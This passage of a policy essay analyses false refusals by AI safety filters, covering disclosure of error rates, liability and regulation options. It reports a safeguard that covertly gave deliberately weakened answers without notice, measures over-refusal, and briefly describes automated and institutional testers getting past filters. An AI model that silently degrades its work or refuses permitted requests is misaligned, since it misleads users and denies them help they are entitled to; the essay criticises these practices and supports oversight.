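Students, independent researchers and staff of small organisations, who may do the same work as approved users but have less evidence of it, are the most likely to remain blocked. Verifying other users can also make their position worse. Suppose 100,000 honest professionals and ten attackers use a model, and the developer verifies 70,000 of the professionals and one attacker. The share of attackers among the remaining users triples, from 0.01% to 0.03%. The cost-ratio rule would then support stricter filters for the 30,000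 honest people left out, although they are no more dangerous than before.

Verification also gives AI companies power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is becoming a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. Anthropic sells its own security scanner, so a rival may need Anthropic's permission to use the same models. Security firms also need separate approval for work they do for customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

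Developers can narrow the gap by offering the results of dangerous work without giving open access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how customers on its Enterprise plans can use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and suggest patches. This helps a company fix its software, but not a researcher who needs to test an unusual attack.

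### Where refused users go

Some refused users give up, some reword the request and others go elsewhere. Kireyev's chat logs show that a refusal can make people less likely to keep using a model, but they don't show where those people go. Nobody appears to have followed refused users from one AI company to another. Less restrictive models are available. In RefusalBench, Mistral Large 3 refused only about 1% of openly harmful prompts. People can also run some models on their own computers, where no company can filter their requests or close their accounts.

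The evidence of displacement is better for convicted drivers. In one New Mexico study, most re-arrests of interlock users happened in cars without the device. A drunk driver is just as dangerous in another car, but an attacker who moves to a weaker AI model may be less dangerous, so the block still prevents any harm that requires the stronger model.

If half of the blocked attackers could get equally good help elsewhere, a correct block would prevent half as much harm, and the probability of danger needed to justify one under the cost-ratio rule would roughly double. But honest users can switch models too, which makes false refusals less harmful and lowers the threshold. Whether the threshold rises or falls overall depends on which group can switch more easily. An attacker can use any model, while the nurse may be allowed to use only the one her hospital has approved.

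## What should be disclosed about refusal errors

Users can retry, appeal or apply for verified access only if they know the system refused them. People choosing between products need to know how often each one refuses harmless requests, and a regulator needs enough evidence to check that rate. Some of these details would also help attackers, so how much a developer should disclose depends on the recipient.

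### The silent safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with one hidden restriction, which made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the description of this limit in the model's system card, the developer's report on its safety tests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that users would get a deliberately weakened answer and no notice. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The cybersecurity and biology filters, by contrast, openly switched users to another model.

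Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic soon told Fortune that it would make the safeguards visible. On June 11 Anthropic revised the system card to state that these requests would also switch to an Opus model.

Anthropic had chosen not to tell users when its filter acted. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. If each block is visible, an attacker can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. The filter therefore has to be robust against such probing, which takes time to achieve and may require a wider safety margin. Anthropic expected a hidden filter to be ready sooner and to make very few false positives, because it could target fewer requests. The company later called this choice "the wrong tradeoff".

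This argument is about how often the filter makes mistakes, but a silent mistake can also do more harm than a visible one. Suppose a graduate student asks for help testing a new way to train a small model, and the filter mistakes this for frontier development. A student who saw the block could ask another model, but one who unknowingly received weakened code might run it, get poor results and conclude that the method does not work.

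Users also cannot report an error they cannot see, so Anthropic would have lost a useful source of information about false positives, and outsiders could hardly have checked its claim that there were few. Anyone who got a disappointing answer about AI research would have had to wonder whether the company had weakened it.

Anthropic's tests of its visible cybersecurity filters suggest that filters don't have to hide blocks from users to work. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block and try again, for up to 400 turns. The attacker completed 5% of the hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8. But testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to find a way past the filters for single questions, and about two more days to extend it to some longer tasks.

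The harm the silent safeguard was meant to prevent was also less immediate than a cyberattack. Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would speed up other AI developers who might lack comparable safeguards, but admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. That is a weak reason to deceive honest users about the quality of their answers.

Most critics accepted that a company may restrict its product. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. It describes the hidden limits as the damaging part. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that the restrictions, especially the secrecy, would hinder academic research. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting AI development requests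 altogether.

### What a refusal notice should contain

A notice can be useful without explaining exactly how to avoid the next block. Users of Anthropic's apps now see a notice whenever the model switches, but customers of a business that builds on Anthropic's API learn of a refusal only if the business tells them.

Many refusals give little explanation. RefusalBench used AI judges to classify the reason for each refusal, and 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals fell under "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues think this is because the models reused a few stock replies. A biologist who receives one cannot tell whether the organism, the method or an old file in the project folder triggered the refusal.

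A better notice would name the restricted category, state whether the trigger was in the message, a file or stored memory, and link to an appeal or verification form. It should not include the classifier's score. An attacker who saw the score fall from 0.92 to 0.85 after changing one word would know to try more changes like it, while most honest users would have little use for the number.

### What developers tell the public

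People cannot yet compare products using the developers' own figures, because each developer measures something different. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave the share of sessions in which the filters triggered. The system cards instead report refusals of harmless test prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows over-refusal in a chart of helpfulness on legitimate requests against safe handling of harmful ones.

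| Disclosure | Measure | Test set or denominator | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 launch | Filters trigger in under 5% of sessions | All sessions, with correct and false blocks combined | None given |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 system card | 0.49% of harmless prompts refused on claude.ai | Prompts on 16 policy areas in seven languages, number not given | ±0.07 points |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 system card | 0.34% of harmless prompts refused on claude.ai | Same areas and languages, without the extra production filters | ±0.06 points |
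| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card | Chart of helpfulness against safety | Sensitive or easily misread requests, without system-level filters | None in the accompanying text |

OpenAI's chart shows both errors together, so a model cannot look better simply by refusing less. But readers cannot use it to tell how often Astra will refuse them. OpenAI warns that it chose difficult cases and that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

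Anthropic's percentages are more precise, but they leave out what users complained about most. The Fable 5 test found that the system refused only 0.49% of harmless prompts with the filters and model switching active, even though the filters blocked almost all biology at launch. The test prompts may have included little biology, and answers from the fallback model may not have counted as refusals, since Anthropic counts only prompts that the model "declined to engage with".

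The September system card for Fable 5.1 gives Fable 5's rate on claude.ai as 0.59% instead of the earlier 0.49%. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its tests. A reader who compared Fable 5.1's 0.34% with the earlier 0.49% would underestimate the improvement.

The margins also help estimate the missing number of prompts. If they are 95% intervals and the responses are independent, the claude.ai figures imply roughly 36,000 responses per model. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless prompts, and Anthropic gives no margin for this result. The true rate could still be as high as 0.008% if there were 36,000 responses, or 0.06% if there were only 5,000. A sample of 5,000 is plausible because the margin for harmful prompts in the same setting is more than three times as wide as it was for Fable 5.

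For its most informative test of false refusals, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used an AI grader to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them each model's filters would block. Anthropic reports the results in a chart but gives no percentages in the text. The sample may miss defenders who had stopped asking Claude because earlier filters blocked them.

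A developer can also publish results for the same model with and without its filters, so that users do not mistake frequent blocks for a sign of a weaker model. According to paddo, Anthropic first did this in a single table in September.

### Ranking categories without giving figures

Anthropic's support page lists the three categories with the lowest false positive rates but gives no figures. These are also the categories in which users pay even for requests blocked before any answer. The lowest rates could still be high, so users cannot tell from a ranking whether the charge is fair.

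Even if the false refusal rate is low, most of the people charged for refusals may have done nothing wrong. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at distillation, one of the three categories Anthropic charges for, and the filter catches 90% of these attempts while blocking 0.02% of harmless requests. Of every million requests, it would correctly block 90 and wrongly block about 200, so 69% of the charges would be mistakes. To justify these charges, Anthropic would need to publish the share of blocks in each category that are correct (the positive predictive value), or refund users whose requests turn out to have been wrongly blocked.

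The ranking also relies on Anthropic's own definition of a false positive, which excludes blocks on the dual-use research that Anthropic restricts. A drug designer could therefore pay for many blocked requests, and none would count as an error.

### What the law requires

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must include in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

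Neither article requires separate rates for false refusals and missed dangerous cases. When dangerous cases are rare, a provider could declare 99.9% accuracy for a system that can still make millions of false refusals. Fable's filters and an alcohol sensor would not normally need such a declaration. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because it refuses requests, and the Act leaves car safety systems mostly to vehicle approval law.

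Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, except small firms, to report at least once a year on their content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. The largest platforms must report twice a year and give the accuracy indicators for each official EU language, which can reveal a filter that works well in German but badly in Maltese. The Act also requires hosting services that remove a post to tell the user why and whether automation played a part.

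These rules cover material that users supply, such as posts and videos. They do not clearly cover an AI model's refusal to write an answer. If they did apply, a silent safeguard like Fable 5's would be hard to reconcile with the duty to give reasons.

Two newer sets of rules apply directly to advanced AI models, but they address failures to prevent harm, not false refusals. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to assess and reduce severe risks. It lists filters and training a model to refuse among the possible measures, but does not call for developers to report how many harmless requests these measures block. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to report critical safety incidents. Developers must also state general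 restrictions on a model's use, but need not disclose how often they enforce these restrictions by mistake.

Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the code and the Californian law. It also publishes over-refusal rates, which neither requires, so it could stop publishing them without breaking either. A regulator that receives reports only of dangerous failures will find it easier to ask for stricter filters than to notice that existing ones are too strict.

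### How many cases a claimed rate needs

If a system has a false refusal rate of *p*, the chance that it refuses none of *n* harmless test requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence, about 3/*n*. Zero false refusals in 6,000 requests therefore supports a rate below 0.05%.

To estimate a rate to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the testers need about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² cases.

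| Claim, at 95% confidence | Harmless cases needed | False refusals in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 6,000 | None |
| Below 0.05% | 9,500 | One |
| Below one in a million | 3 million | None |
| 0.05%, to within 0.01 points | 192,000 | About 96 |
| 5%, to within 1 point | 1,800 | About 91 |

A system with a true error rate of 0.05% would have only a 5% chance of handling 6,000 requests without an error. A system with a rate of 0.005% would have a 74% chance. The last row shows that measuring a high false refusal rate takes far fewer cases, so a developer has little excuse for not reporting the groups that its filters refuse most often.

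These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. In RefusalBench, several models refused all 75 openly harmful requests, and Weidener and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate that starts at 95.1%. But the 75 requests were 15 prompts sent five times each. If a model always treats the same prompt the same way, there are only 15 independent cases, and the interval starts at about 80%.

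Labelling mistakes can also inflate the measured rate. If one in 1,000 requests that graders label harmless is actually dangerous, and the filter correctly blocks it, a false refusal rate of 0.05% will appear to be 0.15%.

A developer knows which requests its filter blocked, so it can label a sample of those instead of labelling 192,000 requests. Suppose it handles 100 million requests in a month and blocks 50,000. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of the blocked requests and find that 600 were harmless, the false refusal rate is about 0.03%, give or take 0.002 percentage points. Outside testers can't do this without access to the logs, which is a good reason to let a regulator's auditors draw the sample.

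The shortcut does not work for missed detections, because they are among the many requests the system allowed. If one allowed request in 100,000 were dangerous, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 to expect to find three. Developers therefore need to measure missed detections mainly with test attacks.

### A specimen disclosure

The table below shows what a developer could publish for each version of a model. The figures are invented, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

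| Subject and users | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous test requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects, all users | 96 of 192,000: 0.05% (0.04–0.06%) | Reported by subject only |
| Clinical care, general users | 120 of 4,000: 3.0% (2.5–3.6%) | 10 of 500: 2.0% (1.1–3.6%) |
| Biology research, general users | 900 of 2,000: 45% (43–47%) | 5 of 500: 1.0% (0.4–2.3%) |
| Biology research, verified users | 40 of 2,000: 2.0% (1.5–2.7%) | 60 of 500: 12% (9–15%) |
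| Defensive security, general users | 360 of 3,000: 12% (11–13%) | 10 of 500: 2.0% (1.1–3.6%) |
| Defensive security, verified users | 30 of 3,000: 1.0% (0.7–1.4%) | 50 of 500: 10% (8–13%) |

The nurse who asks about foxglove could see that the filter blocks about 3% of clinical questions, 60 times the average. A biologist could see how much verification would help. The last column shows the resulting risk to the public, since the looser filter answers more dangerous requests if the wrong person gets an approved account.

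The developer would also have to state the dates of the test, which filters were active, and who labelled the requests and by what rules. It should count requests that it considers dual-use separately, so that it cannot lower its false refusal rate by redefining them as correct blocks. It should report how many blocked users received a fallback answer, and how much time and how many attempts testers had for each dangerous request. Reporting the figures by language would reveal problems that don't show up in the averages.

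### What should stay confidential

The public does not need the classifier's exact threshold, the features that trigger it, or the details of a bypass the developer has not yet fixed. An attacker could use all three, and they would not help an honest user estimate how likely a refusal is. A regulator may need access to them, under confidentiality rules, to investigate a failure.

Developers should also keep the dangerous test prompts private, but they can still allow outside checks. Weidener and colleagues withheld the text of their openly harmful prompts but published the criteria for choosing them, the results for each model and a hash of every prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one letter produces a different code. Researchers who later obtain a prompt through an approved channel can use its hash to confirm that nobody has altered it. Developers should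 keep some harmless test prompts secret as well, because a model trained on the published ones could score well while still refusing as many real users.

Deciding how precisely to publish missed detections is harder. A detailed table could show attackers the subject where the filter is weakest, though determined attackers can discover much of this by trying. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could publish a range, such as "below 5%", and give the regulator the exact rate. SB 53 offers a model for such omissions. It lets developers remove material from their published documents for reasons that include protecting public safety and trade secrets, but they must generally explain what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

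Users' conversations need protection too. Auditors can check most labels after the developer has removed names and other identifying details. The developer should also merge very small groups before publishing refusal rates by group. If only three laboratories used a model for research on a rare virus, a separate row for them could reveal what each was working on.

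## How false refusals by AI could be regulated

A Chinese national standard limits how often an AI model may refuse harmless requests, which publishing error rates does not do. No US or EU law appears to set such a limit.

### What the law covers in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

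| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

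All the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe are meant to prevent harm by AI models, and none limits false refusals.

An earlier version of the *FRONTIER Act*, from July 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), counts false refusals indirectly. It would accept developers' precautions if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Refusing harmless requests reduces those benefits, but a very useful model could still pass this test with a filter far stricter than it needs. Allen and colleagues' test for alcohol sensors has the same weakness.

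The July text also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. The nurse could look up foxglove poisoning in a textbook, so under this definition a developer could not cite catastrophic risk as a reason to refuse her.

Other US measures also focus on danger. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines state laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

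The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices, which could include lying about a refusal rate. It would find it harder to act against a company that openly refused half of all harmless questions. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and many users can avoid a strict model by switching to another.

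### Who pays for each error

A missed detection can cost a developer money or get its product taken off the market, as happened under the June export controls. The FRONTIER Act would add fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan has also proposed a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

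A false refusal mostly hurts the user. If the nurse gets no answer and the child is harmed, the family would struggle to prove that the refusal caused the harm, and the company may never have promised to answer. The company usually loses a customer at most.

Suppose a false refusal does $1 of harm and a missed detection does $999. A developer that bore both costs in full would block a request when the chance of danger exceeded 0.1%. If users bore nine-tenths of the cost of false refusals, the developer's threshold would fall to about 0.01%, and it would block many requests that it should allow.

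But a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. If it also bore only a tenth of the cost of a missed detection, its threshold would return to 0.1%. Stricter liability could therefore either correct a filter that is too loose or make a filter too strict. The type of liability also matters, since the SAFE AI Act's provision on unintended actions would apply most clearly to a model that attacks a third party on its own, and less clearly to one that answers a malicious user's question.

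### Where the comparison with cars holds

Like an alcohol sensor, an AI filter makes a huge number of decisions, and few of them involve anything dangerous. Public acceptance also matters for both. Drivers' anger helped end the seat belt interlock, and users who dislike a strict AI model can stop using it.

But an AI regulator would lack much of what NHTSA relies on. Nobody can write a request with a known intent in the way that a laboratory can mix artificial breath with a known alcohol content. Attackers also adapt, so a measured rate of missed detections can quickly go out of date.

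AI products change much faster than car standards. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and two successors and changed its filters several times. If NHTSA's latest proposed delay takes effect, the automatic braking standard will have taken ten years to go from an act of Congress to full compliance.

A driver whose car won't move may be stranded, but a chatbot user, honest or not, can often switch to a rival product within a minute. Regulators have an annual death toll for drunk driving but not for attacks that use AI, so any break-even cost for a false refusal would be much less certain.

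### A numerical cap

A regulator could prohibit developers from blocking more than, say, 0.1% of harmless requests. Auditors could estimate the rate from a sample of the blocked requests in a company's logs. They would need access to private conversations, written rules for disputed cases, and a definition of refusal that covers both the model and its filters.

A developer could meet a single cap on false refusals by concentrating them on one group. If biology research made up 0.1% of harmless requests, the developer could refuse all of it and still meet a 0.1% cap, provided it refused no other harmless requests. It could also meet the cap by reclassifying harmless subjects as restricted, or by replacing refusals with answers too vague to be useful.

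A cap on false refusals could be dangerous just after someone discovers a new jailbreak. The quickest defence may be to block a wide range of requests until engineers can build a more precise filter, and a developer already at its cap could not legally do this. The regulator could allow a temporary exemption, but developers would then have a reason to declare emergencies often.

US campaigners have focused on the opposite error. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies asked Senate leaders in September for binding safety standards set by the government and for independent evaluations. They did not mention false refusals in their demands.

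### Fixed test questions

A regulator could write a list of questions that every model must answer, instead of auditing real conversations. Poison centres, hospitals and security teams could supply clearly harmless questions, and testers could run them automatically on each new version of a model. The regulator would not need to know how common such questions are in real use.

A filter that blocked 1% of legitimate questions would have a 13% chance of blocking none of the 200 questions in a test, so a shorter test would miss the problem even more often. A developer that knew the questions could also train its filter to allow them without changing how it treats others, so the regulator would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly.

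The regulator would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that pre-release checks work only if the agency can keep up with every frontier model. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could test for both dangerous answers and false refusals.

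### Limits on both errors

China has set limits on both wrongly refusing questions and wrongly answering them. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a translation of a Chinese standard for public generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. Under the standard, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, and answer all others. An appendix of reference methods gives the numerical limits.

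| | Questions the model should refuse | Questions the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number in the question bank | 500 | 500 |
| Minimum number that testers check by hand | 300 | 300 |
| Refusal rate | At least 95% | At most 5% |

A model cannot meet both limits by refusing everything, which breaks the second, or by answering everything, which breaks the first. A model that meets both has a Youden's J of at least 0.90. The best model in RefusalBench scored 0.79, though the prompts were deliberately hard to tell apart.

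A model passes this half of the test if it wrongly refuses no more than 15 of the 300 questions, or 5%. A model that wrongly refuses 3% of such questions in the long run would pass about 98% of the time, and one that wrongly refuses 7% would pass about 10% of the time. The test would therefore fail most models that are well above the limit.

The test is much worse at detecting errors concentrated in one subject. The questions that a model should answer must cover 13 topics, including history, culture, gender and health. If testers chose about 23 questions on each, a model could refuse 15 of the 23 health questions and still pass. Protein design isn't one of these topics. In RefusalBench, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless prompts about protein design.

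The standard requires monthly updates to the question banks, which makes them harder to memorise. But a provider that assesses itself could write easy questions.

Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which suggests that leading Chinese developers consider the limits achievable. But the standard is only a recommended one, and CSET notes that fierce competition and rapid model updates may make its stricter measures hard to enforce.

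### A duty to justify the threshold

Regulators could instead let developers choose their own thresholds but require them to explain the choice. A developer would publish its estimates of the harm from each type of error, its measured error rates by subject and the alternatives it rejected. An outside reviewer would check the reasoning every year and after any major change.

The FRONTIER Act could provide a basis for regulating false refusals. Under the July text, a large developer that significantly changed how it manages catastrophic risk would have to publish a justification within 30 days. A much wider safety margin might count as such a change. Licensed verifiers would also assess the largest developers.

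Supporters of the bill like its flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for not "baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Both are concerned with catastrophic risk, but the same argument applies to false refusals.

Developers could satisfy a weak version of this duty with a page of generalities. Verifiers would also have reason to prefer strict filters. Under the July text, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved failed to reduce catastrophic risk enough, but the listed grounds do not include approving a filter that blocks too many harmless requests. A regulator could correct this by requiring each review to estimate false refusals and penalising verifiers who ignored them.

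### Leaving false refusals to competition

The United States now largely relies on competition to limit false refusals. Users who dislike a strict model can choose another, and the developer loses money until it improves the model. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter within two months of launch, although no rule on false refusals required it to.

Competition can limit false refusals only if users can recognise refusals and compare products. A developer could avoid this pressure by silently weakening answers, as Fable 5's hidden safeguard was meant to do, or by advertising a low refusal rate on easy prompts. Some users also have little choice. A virologist, for example, may find that every leading developer blocks the same work for fear of the same penalties.

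Competition is also a poor way to control misuse that safety systems miss, because most of the victims are not the developer's customers. Users have a reason to choose a model that answers more, even if some of its answers help attackers. A government that left false refusals to the market would still need rules for missed misuse.

### A lower limit for health than for pathogen design

A regulator could combine these options by setting a different tolerance for each subject. The invented example below compares a looser and a stricter filter on both health questions and requests to design pathogens.

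| | Health questions, all users | Pathogen design, general users | Pathogen design, verified users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests a month | 10 million | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| False refusal rate, looser and stricter filter | 0.1% and 1% | 2% and 50% | 2% and 50% |
| Extra false refusals from the stricter filter | 90,000 | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| Cost of those refusals | $450,000 ($5 each) | $960,000 ($200 each) | $480,000 ($200 each) |
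| Extra dangerous requests blocked | 10 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Harm prevented | $50,000 ($5,000 each) | $100 million | $100,000 ($100 million each) |
| Better filter | Looser | Stricter | Looser |

The regulator would tolerate false refusal rates of up to 0.1% for health requests, 50% for pathogen design requests from general users and 2% for the same requests from verified users. The stricter filter for health requests isn't worthwhile, even though each false refusal costs only $5 on average, because it blocks so many people and prevents so little harm.

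The least certain figure is the $100 million of harm from each dangerous pathogen request. If an attack would do $1 trillion of harm, the stricter filter is worthwhile for general users when more than about one in a million missed requests leads to an attack, and for verified users when more than about one in 2,100 does. Experts whose estimates differed by a factor of several hundred could therefore still agree on the same three tolerances.

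A single limit of 0.15% across all three groups would allow about as many false refusals in total as separate limits would. But a developer could meet it by refusing every pathogen researcher, verified or not, and no one with a health question. Separate limits prevent this if someone other than the developer defines the subjects. Otherwise, the developer could classify the nurse's question as toxicology and apply a looser limit.

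Whether to use the stricter filter also depends on how reliable verification is. If one extra dangerous request from a verified account got through every 200 months, instead of every 1,000, the stricter filter would be slightly better for verified users too.

### Free expression and state pressure

A government that limits false refusals also has to define which requests are harmless, and it can use that definition to control speech. Under China's standard, a model should refuse content such as incitement to subvert state power and material that harms the national image, but it should answer some questions about the country's political system and history. A model could meet the 5% limit while refusing criticism that would be lawful elsewhere, because those refusals count as correct under the standard. It could also avoid a false refusal by answering a political question with the official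 view.

The standard also directs providers to set rules for suspending service to users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. A user could therefore lose access to the whole service if the filter repeatedly misclassifies their harmless questions as prohibited.

The US proposals focus on severe harm, so they give officials little direct basis for demanding political censorship. Informal pressure is harder to prevent. A company that needed approval for each release, as under the MONITOR Act, might make its model refuse questions that annoy officials even if no one ordered it to. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and "targeted" emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Publishing officials' requests to change what a model refuses would provide further protection.

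Officials could also misuse a limit on false refusals by calling a model's refusal to endorse a political claim a false refusal and demanding an answer. The First Amendment restricts the US government's power to compel speech, but it is unsettled how far this protects AI models' answers. Applying the limit only to technical subjects such as medicine and software defence would avoid many of these disputes.

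### Whether regulators should set numbers

Without a published limit on false refusals, developers cannot know in advance whether a filter is too strict. Makers of alcohol sensors have the same problem, because NHTSA has not set a target for them. A limit would also counter the pressure that liability puts on developers to block more.

Supporters of regulation distrust companies that set their own rules. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argues that Congress made the mistake of letting social media companies do so. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A developer that can shape the rules on dangerous models in its own favour could do the same with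 rules on false refusals.

Opponents of fixed limits can point to how much the measured rate depends on what counts as a refusal. In Jordan's test, counting the filter's blocks almost quadrupled Claude Opus 5's refusal rate on difficult prompts, so a company's compliance could depend on whether the law counts such blocks. A limit can also become a target, because a developer whose model refuses 1% of harmless questions has little reason to improve if the law allows 5%. If a regulator sets the limit too low, developers may have to answer requests they have good reason to think are dangerous.

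A regulator could instead use a threshold to trigger a review. If a developer's system refused more than 0.5% of harmless clinical questions, for example, the developer would have 30 days to explain why or fix the filter, but would not automatically face a fine. This would reduce the damage from a badly chosen threshold, though a regulator that accepted every explanation would achieve little.

A limit on false refusal rates would depend on how well experts agree about which requests are harmless. If two panels of toxicologists sorted the same 1,000 clinical questions and disagreed about one, a limit of 0.5% would be meaningful. If they disagreed about 50, a developer could meet or exceed the limit depending on which panel the regulator chose.
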